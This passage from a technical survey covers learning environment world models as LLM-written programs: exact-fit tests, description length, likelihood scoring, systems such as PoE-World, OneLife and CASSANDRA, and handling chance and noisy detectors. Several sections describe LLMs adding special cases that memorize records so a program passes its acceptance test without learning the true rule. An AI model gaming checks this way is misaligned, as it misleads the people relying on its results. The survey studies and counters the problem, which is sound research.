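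The same paper withheld all the rules of two unfamiliar games, and none of the five programs for either game passed. For the chess-like game, 40 random games of about 32 moves each produce nearly 1,300 records, far too many to memorize one branch at a time in a few rounds. Special-casing is probably most likely when a program is almost right and gets only a few records wrong.

### The preference for short programs

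A lookup table is a bad theory partly because it is so long. The minimum description length principle turns this into a rule for choosing between programs. It selects the program P with the smallest total

L(P) + L(D | P),

where L(P) is the length of the program in bits and L(D | P) is the number of bits needed to correct its errors on the records D. If a program reproduces every record, the second term is zero and only its length counts.

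Suppose a general rule takes 200 bits to write and each memorized case takes 30. Memorizing is shorter for up to six cases, which take 180 bits, but the rule is shorter from the seventh case on, when memorizing takes 210. A program of L bits gets a prior probability proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, so with six cases the memorized version is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as probable as the rule. With seven cases, the rule is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable as the memorized version, and with eight, about a trillion times.

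*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference for shorter programs to Ray Solomonoff's theory of inductive inference. In that theory, giving shorter programs a higher prior keeps the total expected prediction error below a limit set by the length of the shortest program for the true process. The paper's system, ROTE, prompts an LLM to write concise programs, then weights each one by its prior and its fit to the observations. But these programs predict what other people and robots will do, not how an environment responds to actions. The schema networks of Kansky and colleagues apply the same preference to environment dynamics by adding a fixed penalty for every condition in a rule.

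That penalty works because all schemas have the same simple form. Python has no comparable unit. Counting characters penalizes long variable names, and counting lines makes a call to a physics library count the same as adding two numbers. The choice of language or unit can change the result when only a few hundred bits are involved, even though in theory it changes every length by at most a constant.

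One could instead measure length using the LLM's own probabilities, since a text with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode. But the prompt contains the failed records, and LLMs are good at predicting text that repeats their prompt, so a memorized case could take far fewer than 30 bits. If each case took 5 bits, the 200-bit rule would be shorter only if there were more than 40 cases.

Judging programs by length also does little to catch a single wrong condition. B makes the same mistake if the LLM writes the condition as `target == 4 and not has_key`, which is two characters shorter than the correct `target == 4 and not door_open`.

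Real rules that rarely apply cause a further problem. The tiebreak in the chess-like game decides 2.5% of random games, so a sample of 40 contains one example on average. By the bit counts above, memorizing that example takes 170 fewer bits than learning the rule. But between players who plan ahead, the tiebreak decides about half the games. In other environments, a single odd record may be due to chance, in which case there is no rule to learn from it.

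Researchers mostly ask the LLM to keep its code short. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 mostly rose when Rodionov added such requests, but we can't tell from them whether the LLM removed special cases or just tidied its code.

### Tests that separate rules from cases

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test on data not used in training, but world-model builders often skip this. Dainese and colleagues compute accuracy on the same records that the LLM has to match, and *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* also uses its training games as the acceptance test. Records are scarce, and the LLM can't learn from any that a researcher holds back. Agents that keep acting, such as WorldCoder and Schema, do get a new test with every step.

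Testing a program on new records is not enough to reveal memorization if those records resemble the old ones. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a program that only memorizes. The environment simulates a software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs. One of its rules adds a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. The memorizing program stores up to 10,000 steps of random play and predicts the outcome of the current step by returning that of the most similar stored step.

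The memorizer reproduced all eight ordinary test rollouts exactly, but it scored only 30% on tests designed to exercise every branch of the true rules. Ordinary play kept returning to situations that the memorizer had stored, while the tests also covered rarer ones. Six of the paper's eleven authors work at Quome, the company behind the modeling framework the paper evaluates, but the memorizer doesn't use that framework and its result is easy to believe.

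When the LLMs saw only records and no written rules, programs from two of the three LLMs scored 43% on the same tests, and those from the third, a coding model with 30 billion parameters, scored 33%. The coding model's programs nevertheless reproduced about 90% of the records. That gap could come from special cases or from plausible but wrong general rules. Multiplying the quantities in the tests by ten didn't change the scores, so what the programs got right came from rules, not remembered numbers. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute the low scores to the data, because random play rarely builds up enough debt to reveal how debt causes bugs.

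Even a test for every branch can miss a special case. The correct corridor program has a single branch for the shut door, and B would pass a test of that branch without the key, so the tester has to vary the key and the door separately. Writing a test for every true rule also requires knowing the rules. Schwoebel and colleagues knew them, but an agent in an unknown environment doesn't.

Exhaustive testing is possible only in very small environments. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* compares an LLM-written program for tic-tac-toe with the true game on all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 moves. It finds no error that could affect play. The program listed legal moves for 880 positions where the game was already over, but a planner never looks up moves for finished games.

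### Choosing what to show and what to try

Another option is to hide some of the expected outputs from the LLM. On APPS, the set of programming problems, Dainese and colleagues noticed that the LLM could memorize the outputs shown in its improve requests. They took the examples for those requests only from the first half of each problem's tests, but scored the program on all the tests. A solution counts only if it passes every test, so memorizing the first half isn't enough. They didn't split the records this way in their world-model benchmark, and they don't report how much the split changed the results on APPS.

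An agent can also look for an observation that would distinguish between the candidate programs. Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, compare the programs the LLM has written so far and tell the LLM where they predict different next states. In the corridor, A and B differ at cell 3 with the key and a shut door, so the agent can go there and try to walk right.

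Schwoebel and colleagues measured the benefit of choosing actions this way. They gave an agent 108 candidate versions of the software-project rules, one of them correct, and let it pick the action that would best divide the remaining candidates. The agent needed 11.2 steps on average to find the correct version, compared with 14.7 when it acted at random. With random actions, it also never identified two of the five hidden rules they tried. An agent will have a harder time if the correct version isn't among its candidates.

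Some errors can be found without new observations. B predicts the state `(4, True, False)`, in which the agent stands in the doorway while the door is shut. If someone has declared this state impossible, a simple check will reject the program. Schwoebel and colleagues include such checks in their acceptance test. However, a program can avoid impossible states and still move the agent to the wrong possible one. In a trial with a weak LLM of 3 billion parameters, the test accepted every program, although none was right on all branches.

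A related idea is to give the LLM deliberately invalid next states as negative examples. If the true next state is known, these add nothing for a deterministic program, because a program that predicts the true state already rules out all the others. They could help when the tester knows that a result is impossible but doesn't know what happens instead. Extra examples can also do harm. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* reports that artificial examples from outside normal play made the LLM's programs worse.

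### Prompts against memorization

The simplest countermeasure is to tell the LLM not to memorize. In their refinement prompt, Six and colleagues ask for a compact description of how the environment behaves, not a lookup table. Conditions must refer to types of things, such as walls or keys, rather than the exact grids in the examples, and may not mention episodes or step numbers. The LLM should choose the shortest rule that fits the data, consider cases the examples don't cover, and look for one explanation of conflicting examples instead of adding an exception for each. It should also keep whatever already worked.

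An earlier system by Curtis and colleagues, which Six and colleagues use for comparison, includes a one-line instruction: "Do not overfit to the specific samples." Since both systems include such instructions, comparing their scores doesn't show how much the instructions help.

A broad rule can make a program fit counterexamples without fixing the underlying error, just as a narrow one can. In one printed run of the earlier system, the agent was in a room with a wall of lava, and the LLM's program wrongly predicted that several of the agent's moves would be blocked. The LLM inferred that the agent had walked onto lava, so it removed lava from the list of obstacles. The agent had actually stepped onto empty cells, but the program swapped the grid's two coordinates and checked the wrong cells. The new version named no particular coordinates, as the prompt required, and no longer ruled out the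 moves it had been shown. But it still swapped the coordinates, a mistake that could go unnoticed until the agent entered a room with walls in the middle.

### New levels and changed environments

Moving the door is a more direct test than any of these, because a program that relies on special cases rarely predicts correctly afterward. Games with several levels provide such tests as the agent plays. Researchers can also build the change into an evaluation. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* does this with a protocol called WorldTest. The agent first explores an environment without rewards, for as long as it chooses, and can restart it at any time. It then faces a task in an altered version of that environment. WorldTest scores only behavior, so it can compare people, neural networks and agents that write programs.

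AutumnBench applies the protocol to 43 grid worlds with three tasks each, 129 in all. In the first task, the agent sees a sequence of partly hidden frames and chooses the missing content of the last one from six options. In the second, it must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement without being able to restart. In the third, one of the rules changes during play, and the agent must report when the change happened.

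Programs that special-case the data do especially badly on this last task. An agent with program B would wrongly conclude that the rules had changed as soon as it ran into the shut door while holding the key. AutumnBench gives no points for answering too early and partial credit for answering late.

The published results compare people with five LLMs from 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The LLMs acted directly instead of writing programs, and people scored higher on all three kinds of task. The human score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each problem, so it represents a careful participant rather than an average one. The five LLMs are also much weaker than current ones.

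How people explored may matter more here than the scores. They spent about an eighth of their actions on restarts, and often then repeated much of what they had done before. The LLMs restarted far less, and repeated less of the earlier sequence when they did. An agent in the corridor could repeat a sequence with one thing changed to find out whether the key or the open door lets it through.

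## How programs represent chance

An acceptance test that requires a program to reproduce every record fails when the environment involves chance. If 2% of transitions are random exceptions to the rules, the correct deterministic program matches all of 50 records with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, and all of 1,000 records with probability 0.98¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a billion. A program that matches all 1,000 has almost certainly memorized the 20 or so exceptions.

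Lowering the pass mark to 98% doesn't help much. In the corridor, version B could still pass, even though it lets an agent with the key walk through the shut door. The test has to distinguish random exceptions from rules the program is missing.

### From exact fit to likelihood

A probabilistic world model returns a probability for every possible next state instead of a single prediction. Its score is the log-likelihood of the records,

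ℓ(P) = Σₜ log P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),

which adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that program P gave to what actually happened. The score is 0 if P gave every observed result a probability of 1, and it falls as the records become more surprising under P. A deterministic program gives probability 0 to everything except its one prediction. Since log 0 is −∞, a single exception rules it out. WorldCoder's exact-fit constraint is what remains of this score when the only probabilities available are 0 and 1.

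Suppose 20 of 1,000 records are exceptions, and each transition has only one possible alternative to the normal result. A program that gives probability q to the normal result and 1 − q to the alternative scores 980 log q + 20 log(1 − q). With natural logarithms, that is −149 for q = 0.9, −98 for q = 0.98 and −139 for q = 0.999. The best q is the actual share of normal results, so likelihood penalizes a program for setting q too high or too low. A program that lacks a rule and gets 100 of the records wrong scores −325 at best, with q = 0.9.

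Likelihood also separates A from B in the corridor. Suppose both versions allow a 2% chance of an exception, and the agent, holding the key, walks into the shut door ten times and stays in place each time. Version A gives this a probability of 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82, and version B gives it 0.02¹⁰, about 1 in 10¹⁷. A missing rule produces the same error in the same situation every time, unlike random exceptions, which are scattered over many situations.

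Scoring by likelihood also weakens the incentive to add special cases. In the minimum description length total L(P) + L(D | P), the second term is now −log₂ of the likelihood. A branch that memorizes one of the 20 exceptions reduces that term by about log₂(0.98/0.02) ≈ 5.6 bits. If the branch takes 30 bits to write, as in the earlier example, adding it increases the total. Without the length penalty L(P), the branch would still improve the score.

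Whether an event counts as chance depends on how much the state contains. Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025) point out in *One Life to Learn* that the random events in a computer game come from a deterministic pseudo-random number generator, so a program could in principle predict them all from the generator's internal state. But if two zombies draw from the same stream of numbers, the program would have to update them in exactly the order the game does, which Khan and colleagues compare to tracking every molecule in a gas. The useful law is something like "zombies wander, but chase the player when close". A test that requires an exact match with the recording can reject that law even if it is correct, because the zombie happened to step in a different direction from the one predicted.

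In card and dice games, the LLM can take the probabilities from the written rules. Elsewhere, the agent has to estimate them from its records. In the systems below, the LLM proposes rules and a numerical optimizer estimates how reliable each one is.

### Many small programs with weights

*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single transition function with hundreds of small programs called experts. Each describes one effect on one kind of object. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, one learned expert sets the player's horizontal velocity to −1 when the player does nothing while standing on a conveyor belt. Another represents a jump to the right as a sequence of seven vertical velocities.

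PoE-World produces its experts by giving GPT-4o a few recorded steps as text and asking for possible causes of each change. In the prompt's example, the player is touching both a ladder and an unidentified object, and its vertical velocity becomes −4. Either contact could be the cause. WorldCoder would have to put one cause in its program and keep it until a counterexample appeared. PoE-World writes an expert for each and uses later data to choose between them.

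The LLM writes ordinary deterministic Python, because this worked much better than asking for probabilistic programs. Piriyakulkij and colleagues suspect the reason is that the training data contains much more ordinary Python. An interpreter then converts each expert's output into probabilities. If the expert sets a velocity to −2, the interpreter gives −2 a high probability and every other value a small one. If the expert doesn't set an attribute, the interpreter treats all its values as equally likely.

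The combined prediction is a product of experts,

p(oₜ₊₁ | history) ∝ ∏ᵢ pᵢ(oₜ₊₁ | history)^θᵢ,

where oₜ₊₁ is the next observation, the history contains all observations and actions so far, pᵢ is the distribution from expert i, and θᵢ is its weight. The sign ∝ means that the products still need to be divided by their sum so that they add up to 1.

In one example, a creature can go left, stay or go right. One expert gives these moves probabilities of (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and has weight 1. Another gives (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and has weight 0.5, so its probabilities are replaced by their square roots, about (0.447, 0.775, 0.447). Multiplying the two experts' values for each move gives (0.358, 0.077, 0.045), and dividing by their sum, 0.480, gives final probabilities of about (0.75, 0.16, 0.09). If the second expert had weight 1, the result would be (0.67, 0.25, 0.08), and with weight 0 it would have no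 influence. A weight above 1 sharpens an expert's distribution, so the first expert alone with weight 2 would give "left" a probability of 0.97.

If one expert gives an outcome probability 0, the product for that outcome is also 0, whatever the other experts predict. The interpreter adds noise to prevent this. An expert that has no prediction for an attribute can give it a uniform distribution, which multiplies every outcome by the same factor. That factor cancels when the products are divided by their sum, so the expert has no effect on the combined prediction for that attribute.

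Combined in this way, deterministic programs can represent a coin flip by making contradictory predictions. If one expert predicts "left" with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and another predicts "right" with (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), equal weights of 1 give (0.47, 0.06, 0.47). To make "left" twice as likely as "right", the first expert's weight must exceed the second's by 1/3, because each expert gives its own direction 8 times the probability of the other and the cube root of 8 is 2.

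The L-BFGS optimizer chooses the experts' weights to maximize the log-likelihood minus a penalty on large weights. PoE-World then deletes every expert whose weight is below 0.01, and repeats the process when new observations arrive. An expert that makes wrong predictions about the ladder doesn't need debugging, because its weight falls below the threshold and PoE-World deletes it.

Computing the product for whole observations would be impractical. With ten attributes of nine possible values each, the sum would run over 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible next observations. Piriyakulkij and colleagues therefore treat the attributes as independent of each other given the history, so each attribute has its own sum of nine terms, for 90 terms in total. This assumption also causes problems, which are discussed later in this section.

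PoE-World and WorldCoder both learned to model Montezuma's Revenge from a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames. Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested them on 1,000 random frames of the game and on an altered version with more ladders and enemies. The table shows the share of correct predictions.

| Montezuma's Revenge | WorldCoder | PoE-World |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes of moving objects, demonstration | 0.75 | 0.93 |
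| Attributes of moving objects, random frames | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Attributes of moving objects, altered version | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Whole observation, random frames | 0.10 | 0.31 |

PoE-World is 18 points ahead in each of the first three rows. Both systems lose 17 points between the demonstration and the random frames, so PoE-World's advantage comes from fitting the game better to begin with, not from generalizing better. Its accuracy on whole observations is still low, because one wrong attribute makes the whole prediction wrong. If each frame had about four moving attributes and the errors were independent, accuracy on whole observations would be 0.58⁴ ≈ 0.11 for the other system and 0.76⁴ ≈ 0.33 for PoE-World, close to the reported values. In Pong, the other game tested, the systems predicted random frames about equally well. A random player rarely hits the ball, so those frames hardly test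 the rules of the game.

WorldCoder wrote fewer than 100 lines of code for Montezuma's Revenge, and PoE-World wrote more than 4,000. Piriyakulkij and colleagues conclude that a single large program is intractable even for Atari games. *Mind-Studio* (2026) gives a reason to doubt this. It reports that one complete program for Montezuma's Revenge, written by an LLM in a single pass, predicts the result of each action better than an ensemble baseline does. Its LLM also gets a file describing the game's objects and actions, which is more information than WorldCoder had. WorldCoder's poor result in 2025 may be due more to the prompts and the LLM of the time than to a general limit of single programs.

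### Laws that apply only under certain conditions

OneLife, Khan and colleagues' system, keeps the weighted product but gives each small program, called a law, a fixed structure. Each law has a precondition, which checks whether the law applies to the current state and action, and an effect, which returns distributions for the variables it changes. In a mining law that OneLife learned, acting on a stone tile while carrying a pickaxe adds one stone to the player's inventory. This law makes no prediction about zombies, or about anything when the player is facing a tree.

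For each variable in a recorded step, only the laws that apply and make a prediction about it enter the product, so only their weights change. Leaving out the other laws saves computation. Khan and colleagues argue that it also avoids the noise that irrelevant experts add in PoE-World by contributing uniform distributions. But an exactly uniform distribution cancels out of the formula and doesn't affect the fit, so any gain in accuracy must come from something else, perhaps experts that aren't quite uniform or the way the optimizer behaves with hundreds of experts.

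Khan and colleagues tested OneLife on Crafter-OO, their version of Crafter. In this two-dimensional survival game, the player gathers wood and stone, makes tools and fights zombies. Crafter-OO provides the complete state as structured data, with more than 100 entries, so OneLife doesn't have to recognize objects in images. The agent learns from one episode and gets no rewards. An LLM controls its exploration, and it survives for about 400 steps on average, compared with 100 for random play.

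The explorer gets more guidance than the paper's title suggests. The prompt states that the world may contain hostile creatures, that the player can gather materials and craft items, and that some resources probably require a tool. It doesn't give specific rules, such as which materials a pickaxe needs. Even with these hints, the explorer often failed to find out how to make the more advanced tools, and it tended to forget what it had learned.

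After the episode, an LLM writes laws to explain each change in the recorded states. For skeletons, it wrote one law in which they stand still and another in which they move at random. The weights then determine how much each law counts. PoE-World uses ten prompting procedures designed for Atari physics, whereas OneLife uses a single general one.

An exact match is a poor measure of success in such a game, so Khan and colleagues defined two others. The first, state ranking, tests whether the model can distinguish the true next state from false ones. Small programs create the false states by breaking the game's rules, for example by making the action for a wooden pickaxe produce a stone sword. The model assigns a probability to each of 7 to 11 candidate states, one of which is the true state. "Rank 1" is the share of cases in which the true state comes first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is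 the average of 1/rank for the true state, so first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5.

State fidelity measures how close the model's simulated states are to the real ones. The model samples a next state, and the score is the number of edits needed to turn that sample into the state that actually followed. Fewer edits are better, but even a perfect model wouldn't reach zero. If a cow is equally likely to go left or right, a sample from the correct distribution will differ from the cow's actual move half the time.

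| Model | Rank 1 | MRR | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.5% | 0.322 | 121.5 |
| WorldCoder | 0.0% | 0.264 | 27.2 |
| OneLife's laws, PoE-World's weight fitting | 10.8% | 0.351 | 10.6 |
| OneLife's laws, no learned weights | 13.0% | 0.429 | 8.5 |
| OneLife | 18.7% | 0.479 | 8.8 |

WorldCoder never ranked the true state first. Its program predicts a single next state and gives no measure of how plausible the others are. OneLife had a higher mean reciprocal rank than the version with PoE-World's weight fitting in 16 of 23 scenarios, each testing one part of the game, such as collecting coal or fighting a skeleton. PoE-World's prompts work only for Atari games, so Khan and colleagues had to replace them with their own, and the comparison covers only the fitting method.

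Even at its best, OneLife ranks the true state first less than one time in five against distractors that break the game's rules. The learned weights improved this ranking but made the simulated states slightly less accurate.

In a separate planning test, the researchers wrote two plans for each of three tasks. They ran every plan ten times, both in the real game and in OneLife's model, to see whether the plan that did better in the game also did better in the model.

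| Task and plans | Reward in the game | Reward in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Zombies: make a sword first / fight at once | 2.0 / 1.0 | 2.03 / 1.67 |
| Stone: make a pickaxe first / mine at once | 3.0 / 0.0 | 3.0 / 0.0 |
| Swords: reuse one table / new table for each | 4.0 / 2.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |

The model assigned the better plan a higher reward in all three tasks, some of which took more than 30 steps. That is encouraging, but random guessing would also get all three right one time in eight. Mining and crafting follow fixed rules, and the model's rewards for those tasks match the true ones exactly. Chance matters most in the zombie task, where the model predicted clearly too high a reward for the worse plan, 1.67 instead of 1.0. A planner that searches for its own plans would also create many more opportunities for error than a comparison of two plans written by people.

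### Code for the rules, a learned network for chance

Products of small programs suit variables with a handful of possible values. They are less suitable for the number of customers a shop will have tomorrow, which may range from zero to hundreds. Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2026), in *CASSANDRA*, use code only for the deterministic part of the environment and learn the rest statistically. If s stands for the deterministic variables and x for the random ones, the model has the form

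p(sₜ, xₜ | past, action) = p(sₜ | past, action) · p(xₜ | sₜ, past, action).

In a shop, the price of a new oven belongs to the first factor, and the customers' reaction belongs to the second.

GPT-4.1-mini, an LLM, writes the code for the first factor from the environment's documentation. The code has separate functions for the effects of actions, the conditions under which an action is valid, and the changes that happen every day regardless of what the agent does. When a prediction fails, the LLM generates three possible edits, each of which adds, removes or replaces one function. To guard against edits that fix only the failed prediction, CASSANDRA accepts the best one only if it also improves predictions on another 300 transitions.

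For the second factor, CASSANDRA uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. Satisfaction might point to the number of customers, and that to the day's sales. Each variable then has a probability distribution that depends on the variables pointing to it:

p(xₜ | …) = ∏ᵥ p(xₜ,ᵥ | variables pointing to v, …).

To find good arrows, the LLM first puts the variables in a plausible causal order and suggests connections. A search procedure then adds, removes and reverses arrows at random to improve the score

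average log-likelihood − λ₁ · (number of arrows)/(number of variables)² + λ₂ · log p("yes").

The last term is the LLM's probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the diagram fits the description of the environment. With λ₁ = 10 and the eight variables of a simulated coffee shop, an extra arrow adds a penalty of about 0.16. With λ₂ = 100, a drop in the probability of "yes" from 99% to 50% adds a penalty of about 68. In practice, the LLM can therefore rule out a diagram, and the data determine which of the remaining diagrams is chosen.

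A neural network learns the distribution of each random variable. For continuous quantities it uses quantile regression, which can predict, for example, a number of customers that a day's total will stay below with probability 0.9. During training, the penalty for this quantile is 9 for predicting ten customers too few and 1 for predicting ten too many, so the network learns a value that is too low on only one day in ten. Several such quantiles can describe a lopsided distribution without assuming a particular formula for it. However, this part of the model is no longer readable code, so a person can inspect the arrows but not the numbers behind them.

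Lymperopoulos and colleagues ran planners with this model in two simulated businesses. In one, a coffee shop, the agent sets prices and orders stock for 50 days. The planners used the real simulator for the deterministic part, so that only the models of chance differed.

| Model of the random variables | Money after 50 days |
|---|---|
| CASSANDRA | 9,951 ± 820 |
| Each variable predicted independently | 4,853 ± 3,689 |
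| Arrows found without the LLM | 1,670 ± 1,475 |
| Variables in one chain, in random order | 988 ± 698 |

The full model captured the tendency of satisfied customers to bring in more customers on the same day, which the description didn't mention. The version with independent variables missed this effect and sometimes went bankrupt. Misplaced arrows in the diagram did more damage than having no arrows. CASSANDRA's own diagram also had a mistaken arrow, between the stocks of coffee and milk, but it apparently did little harm.

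The usual measure of accuracy does not reveal these differences. CASSANDRA's typical error was 128.8 for money and 32.6 for customers, compared with 126.1 and 37.0 for the independent version. The random chain had the smallest error for customers, 30.3, but earned the least. The errors are measured separately for each variable, so they don't show whether the model predicts realistic combinations.

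The second business, a theme park, is harder. The agent has to build rides, set prices and hire staff without running out of money. After ten days, CASSANDRA was still in business in 95% of runs and the independent version in 90%. After 50 days, the figures were 95% for CASSANDRA, 47% for the random chain and 29% for the independent version. The independent version's average error for the random variables was nearly the same as CASSANDRA's, 0.254 compared with 0.248 on a common scale. WALL-E, a system that has an LLM predict each next state, stayed in business in 27% of runs, but the cost of its LLM calls meant the researchers had to limit its search to a tiny fraction of CASSANDRA's.

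These results have several caveats. All five researchers also helped create the theme park simulator. The theme park training data came from a planner with access to the real simulator, which an agent in an unfamiliar business wouldn't have. CASSANDRA also needs a good written description of the environment and advance knowledge of which variables are random. The comparison with its own independent version is the most informative, since the two differ only in how they handle chance.

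### When one random event changes several variables

A model that treats variables as independent can give probability to states that can't occur. Suppose a fair coin flip controls a door and a light. Heads opens the door and turns on the light, and tails shuts the door and turns off the light. The model correctly learns that the door is open half the time and the light is on half the time, but it gives each of the four combinations a probability of 0.25. Half its probability therefore goes to two impossible states, an open door with the light off and a shut door with the light on.

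Each additional variable that depends on the same coin makes this worse. With ten such variables, only 2 of the 1,024 combinations are possible, and the independent model gives them a total probability of about 0.2%. Errors also accumulate over time. If the coin decides the door and the light anew at each step, a simulated sequence of ten steps has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of containing no impossible states. Testing one variable at a time will not detect the problem, because the model gives each variable the correct probabilities.

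PoE-World and OneLife both make this assumption. One of OneLife's laws for skeletons gives three equally likely values to the horizontal position (one less, unchanged, one more) and three to the vertical position. These combine into nine equally likely positions, four of them diagonal from where the skeleton started. If skeletons can only move along one axis at a time, like the player, the law puts 4/9 of its probability on impossible moves.

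Predicting each variable independently causes no errors when nothing is random or when the state already includes the common cause. For example, if a switch controls both a door and a light, and the state records the switch's position, separate rules for the door and the light will always agree. Errors arise only when new randomness affects several variables in the same step.

One remedy is a hard constraint, a condition that a predicted state must satisfy. Requiring the door to be open exactly when the light is on removes the two impossible combinations. The remaining two each have a probability of 0.25, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the correct 0.5 each.

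With a biased coin, this no longer works. If heads comes up 80% of the time, the independent model gives 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the open door with the light on, and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 to the shut door with the light off. After the constraint removes the other combinations, rescaling gives 0.94 and 0.06 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. Every simulated state is now possible, but tails is far too rare. The model could compensate by learning a probability of 2/3 for each variable, since (2/3)² is four times (1/3)², but only if the constraint is applied during fitting. Piriyakulkij and colleagues fit PoE-World's weights without its constraints and apply them afterward, so their method can produce this distortion.

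In PoE-World, a predicted state has to satisfy only one of the constraints, because the physics of a video game can be odd. For example, a player climbing down a ladder may overlap the platform the ladder is attached to, which a strict rule about platforms would forbid. Adding the constraints barely changed PoE-World's prediction accuracy, but its planner succeeded more often with them.

Constraints can rule out combinations of values, but they can't represent how much more likely one possible combination is than another. For example, a coffee shop can have satisfied customers and still have a bad day, so a rule shouldn't exclude that combination, even if it is unlikely. The model needs a joint distribution, which gives a probability to each combination. For ten variables with two values each, a complete table has 1,023 free probabilities, far too many to estimate from a few records. A model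 that treats the variables as independent has only 10, but it can't represent the connections between them. A Bayesian network is a compromise that needs 19 if the variables form a chain in which each depends only on the one before. For the door and the light, the network needs the probability that the door is open and the probability that the light is on for each position of the door, which is enough to represent the biased coin exactly.

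Ordinary code can also do this directly:

```python
heads = random.random() < 0.8
door_open = heads
light_on = heads
```

A program like this never produces an impossible state, and anyone reading it can see why the door and the light agree. Fitting it to data is harder than running it, because the records include the door and the light but not the coin. Computing the likelihood of each record means adding up the probabilities of all the coin flips that could have led to it. This is easy for one flip with two outcomes, but a program with 20 hidden flips per step has 2²⁰, or about a million, possibilities for each record.

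## Objects, hidden variables and noisy sensors

The coin example assumed that the door and the light were named variables. A program's rules can only refer to named variables, but a camera produces pixels and a web page produces text. Something has to turn the raw observation into a variable such as `door_open` before an LLM can write a rule about doors. In most published experiments, people did that work in advance.

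### Where the variables come from

PoE-World's variables were ready-made, like WorldCoder's lists of objects and the structured data in Crafter-OO. Piriyakulkij and colleagues took the variables from OCAtari, a tool that extracts objects and their positions from Atari games, and patched the tool by hand for each game.

Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, supplied their LLM with Python classes that define the states, actions and observations. In a problem with a tiger behind one of two doors, the state has a single field, `tiger_location`, so whoever wrote the class had already identified the variable that matters. For a robot that had to find an apple, the researchers also scanned the empty room and built a map of obstacles and a graph of which objects stand on which. They put up printed markers so the robot could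 locate itself, and used an existing detector to find objects in the camera images. They list this reliance on human design as a limitation.

*Mind-Studio* gives a rough idea of how much such help improves accuracy. The file it gives the LLM about each game also describes the fixed layout, such as the coordinates of maze walls. In Montezuma's Revenge, the test measured how often the program predicted the player's position to the exact pixel after one step. Without the file, this share fell from 46% to 24% when Qwen3-Coder wrote the program and from 35% to 14% when Qwen3-Max-Thinking did. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it hardly changed, from 31% to 30%.

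### When the detector is wrong

Suppose a detector reads the corridor from a camera and sometimes mistakes the open door for a shut one. The agent has the key, stands in cell 3 and walks through the open door. If the detector makes this mistake both before and after the step, the recorded step is `(3, True, False)`, "right", `(4, True, False)`. Version A, which has the correct rule for the door, fails to reproduce this record, while Version B, which lets an agent with the key walk through the shut door, reproduces it exactly. An exact-fit test would therefore reject the correct program and could accept the wrong one.

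Small error rates can cause this. If a scene has 20 objects and the detector misses each one in 1% of frames, the probability of at least one miss in a two-frame record is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%. A detector can also mix up objects that look alike. If two skulls at positions 10 and 50 each move one step to the right, a correct rule predicts 11 and 51. If the detector swaps their names in the second frame, the record shows 51 and 11, as if each skull had jumped across the room.

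The LLM can't account for such a record by improving the rule, because the rule is already right. It can only add a special case or drop a correct condition.

### Learning the vocabulary

OPINE-World, an agent from July 2026, has to define its own types of objects for the ARC-AGI-3 games because it starts from rendered frames. In one game, clicking a square changes it to the next color in a fixed order, and in later levels the click also changes some of its neighbors. There are 4,096 places to click, but the effect depends only on which square the click hits. Once the program has a type of object for these squares, the rule takes only a few lines of code.

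Rodionov's agents and Schema also leave the choice of objects to the LLM. OPINE-World adds a statistical test of that choice. It keeps English notes of guesses, rejected explanations and open questions, and a Python program that turns each frame into a list of objects and predicts what they will do. It also keeps a table of how often each outcome followed each action, for each type of object and kind of surroundings.

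Suppose the table shows that "right" moved the player six times and did nothing four times. The games are deterministic, so type, action and surroundings as currently described can't be all that matters. To measure how mixed the results are, OPINE-World estimates the probability of each effect e as

q(e) = (1 + count of e) / (m + n),

where n is the number of observations and m is the number of kinds of effect seen in the game. It then divides the entropy of these probabilities by log m, which gives a value between 0 (always the same effect) and 1 (all effects equally likely). With two kinds of effect, the probabilities here are 7/12 and 5/12, and the value is 0.98.

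The LLM may now propose a new property, "is there a wall on the right?" If the player moved all six times there was no wall and stayed put all four times there was one, the weighted average for the two groups is 0.59. It keeps falling as more consistent results come in. OPINE-World accepts such a property if it lowers the value by at least 0.05 and at least one group has three or more observations, nearly all with the same effect.

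A wrong rule doesn't produce mixed results in the table. If the program predicts that the player moves two cells when the player always moves one, the vocabulary is adequate, and replaying the records exposes the wrong number. Mixed results suggest a problem with the vocabulary but don't identify it. The program may lack a property, put two different kinds of object into one type, confuse objects between frames or ignore earlier events. OPINE-World has to try a change and replay the whole history to see whether the new program works.

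The agent also uses the table to decide what to try next. For each type of object and action, it draws a random value from Beta(1 + s, 1 + n − s), where s of n observations showed the most common effect, and ranks the pairs by one minus that value. This score averages 0.50 for an untested pair, 0.42 for the mixed pair above, and 0.08 for a pair that gave the same result ten times out of ten. The agent therefore tends to test pairs that it hasn't tried or can't explain. Once the wall property accounts for the mixed results, the agent can treat that pair as understood and test others instead.

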